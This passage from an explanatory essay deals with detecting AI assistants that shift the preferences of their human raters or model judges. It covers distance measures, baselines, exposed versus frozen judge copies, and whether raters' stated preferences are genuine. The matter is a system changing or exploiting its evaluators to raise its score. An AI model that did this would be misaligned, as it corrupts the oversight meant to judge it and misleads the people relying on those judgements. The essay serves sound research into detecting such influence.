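| all choose it in 90% | 40 points | 40 points | 1 bit |
| half choose it in 30%, half in 70% | 0 | 20 points | 1 bit |

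The average does not show the split in the last row. The Jensen–Shannon divergence does, but it is the same for all three rows because it doesn't depend on how far apart the values are. The Wasserstein distance is the most informative here. But it would be zero if half the nurses swapped preferences with the other half, so researchers should also measure how much each person's preferences changed.

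None of these measures reliably reveals influence on a small minority of users, either. If an assistant shifts the preferences of 2 per cent of its users by 50 points and does not affect the rest, the average shift and the Wasserstein distance are both only about one point. Detecting a one-point average shift would take more than 6,000 people per group.

Random error also counts against the cumulative budget, because distances cannot be negative and so errors add up instead of cancelling. With 175 people per group, the measured distance from the baseline would be about 1.7 points in a typical week even if the assistant had no influence, and over half a year this would appear to use up about 44 units. Any practical budget would have to subtract the distance expected from chance alone.

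### Compared with what?

The measured shift also depends on the baseline. Suppose, in addition to the figures above, that another group of nurses learned to judge summaries from an experienced colleague and ended up choosing the confident style in 59 per cent of pairs. The same 60 per cent then gives four different results:

| Baseline | Preference for the assistant's style | Shift due to the assistant |
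|---|---|---|
| The same nurses at the start | 50% | 10 points |
| Nurses without an assistant | 54% | 6 points |
| Nurses with the comparison version | 57% | 3 points |
| Nurses taught by a colleague | 59% | 1 point |

People's initial preferences are the weakest baseline because preferences change even without tampering. Chen and colleagues found that 17 of 18 unchanged models on Chatbot Arena received significantly more "both are bad" votes over time, so a developer who tracked any one of those 17 would have concluded that it was getting worse. When they estimated the monthly drift from votes on other models and subtracted it, the average rise fell from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. They suggest that exposure to better AI raised people's standards. If so, AI did induce a shift in preferences, but the shift lowers the ratings of any system that stays the same.

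The nurses without an assistant correspond to the do-nothing baseline that Carroll and colleagues use, which is the natural choice for measuring an induced preference shift. This baseline becomes harder to apply once nearly everyone uses AI, because nurses without this assistant may use another one at home or copy the style of colleagues who have it.

Kanwal and Tran propose varying the baseline with the setting. For an educational system, they suggest a comparison with a human tutor, since tutors are supposed to change their students. They also warn that a baseline of no intervention is not enough when people are already on a harmful path, such as addiction. The nurses could face a milder version of this problem. If overwork would have made them careless, an assistant that kept their standards high would be far from the baseline and would use up its budget, even though its influence was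 good.

### Exposed and frozen model judges

Model judges allow a cleaner comparison than people or animals, because nobody can test the same rat infected and uninfected at the same time. Developers can copy a judge before training begins, let one copy read and score the system's output, and keep the other frozen. Afterwards, both copies score the same fixed pairs.

Suppose the copies disagree on 100 of 1,000 pairs. In 80 of these, only the exposed copy prefers the system's style, and in the other 20, only the frozen copy does. The shift is (80 − 20) / 1,000, or 6 percentage points. If exposure had no effect on the judge's taste, the disagreements should split about evenly, and a split of 80 to 20 would almost never happen by chance.

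Both copies of the judge must use the same scoring protocol. In *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making* (2026), a judge based on Gemma-4 rated its own medical outputs higher than other models' under one protocol and lower under another, a difference of 5.27 points. If the two copies used different protocols, researchers could mistake such a difference for a change in the judge.

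The exposed copy should score the pairs twice, once with its earlier context and once without, to separate the effects of context from those of retraining. If the developers retrained the judge, they also need a third copy, retrained on the same amount of text from an unrelated system, because any retraining can change a judge's preferences.

Comparing the copies also shows whether the system has changed the judge or only learned to exploit it. If the frozen copy approves of the system's later answers as much as the exposed copy does, the judge's standards have not changed in any way that helps the system, but if only the exposed copy approves, they have. Even a thousand pairs would show only how one judge responds, so developers would have to repeat the test with several judges.

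### Which changes are legitimate?

A perfect version of this study could show that an assistant changed the nurses' preferences, how much it changed them, and that it did so because this raised its score, but not whether the nurses are worse off. Similarly, the scores alone could not distinguish Bob's conversion to conspiracy theories from Diana's nudges to exercise.

Keswani and colleagues found a similar difficulty in a study where no AI system was trying to influence the participants. Over several sessions, some participants began to consider fewer facts about the patients when deciding who should get a kidney. They might have worked out what mattered most to them, or grown tired of weighing eight facts at a time. Researchers can't tell which from the choices alone, but most people would want an AI system to follow the first kind of change and ignore the second.

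Measuring whether a new preference survives a break from the assistant, for instance, can still narrow the disagreement. But deciding what counts as an improvement is a moral judgement, and Kanwal and Tran accept that their limits depend on such judgements too.

### Are the stated preferences real?

The design assumes that the nurses already have preferences that the assistant could change. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues question this assumption in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026). In one public dataset, a rater scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which someone's scores for identical content differed by at least 15 points, and judged that in 25 of them the content gave people no reason to hold a stable preference.

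People may not notice when someone replaces their choice. In an experiment reported in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 raters chose the better of two AI answers and then explained their choice. In 200 cases, the page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They failed to detect 91 per cent of these swaps, and many gave reasons for preferring the answer they had rejected. This suggests that an evaluator's explanation is weak evidence of what she wanted. It doesn't show that the original choices were random, because the two answers no longer appeared side by side and the raters may have forgotten which one they chose.

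Surveys of people's general preferences only partly predict how they rate particular answers. For example, a nurse could sincerely say that she values caution and still choose the confident summary. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared what 1,396 people said they valued in AI answers with their ratings of 29,347 answers. People who gave a quality high priority tended to favour models that others saw as strong on it, but they did not favour answers that scored higher on simple text measures of that quality. The ratings also depended on features that the survey had not mentioned, such as length and formatting.

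Ghafouri and colleagues suggest treating a preference as more genuine if it is stable over time, survives changes in wording, fits with the person's related attitudes and predicts what they do. The study could test whether the nurses' preferences predict their behaviour by letting them choose which version to use for their own work. If they say they prefer confident summaries but pick the plain version when a patient depends on it, the shift is probably more in how they rate summaries than in what they want from them.

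A system can still gain by changing a preference that its evaluators barely hold, and such preferences may be the easiest to change. Kanwal and Tran cite research that found that making a choice is most likely to change people's preferences when those preferences were already weak or uncertain.
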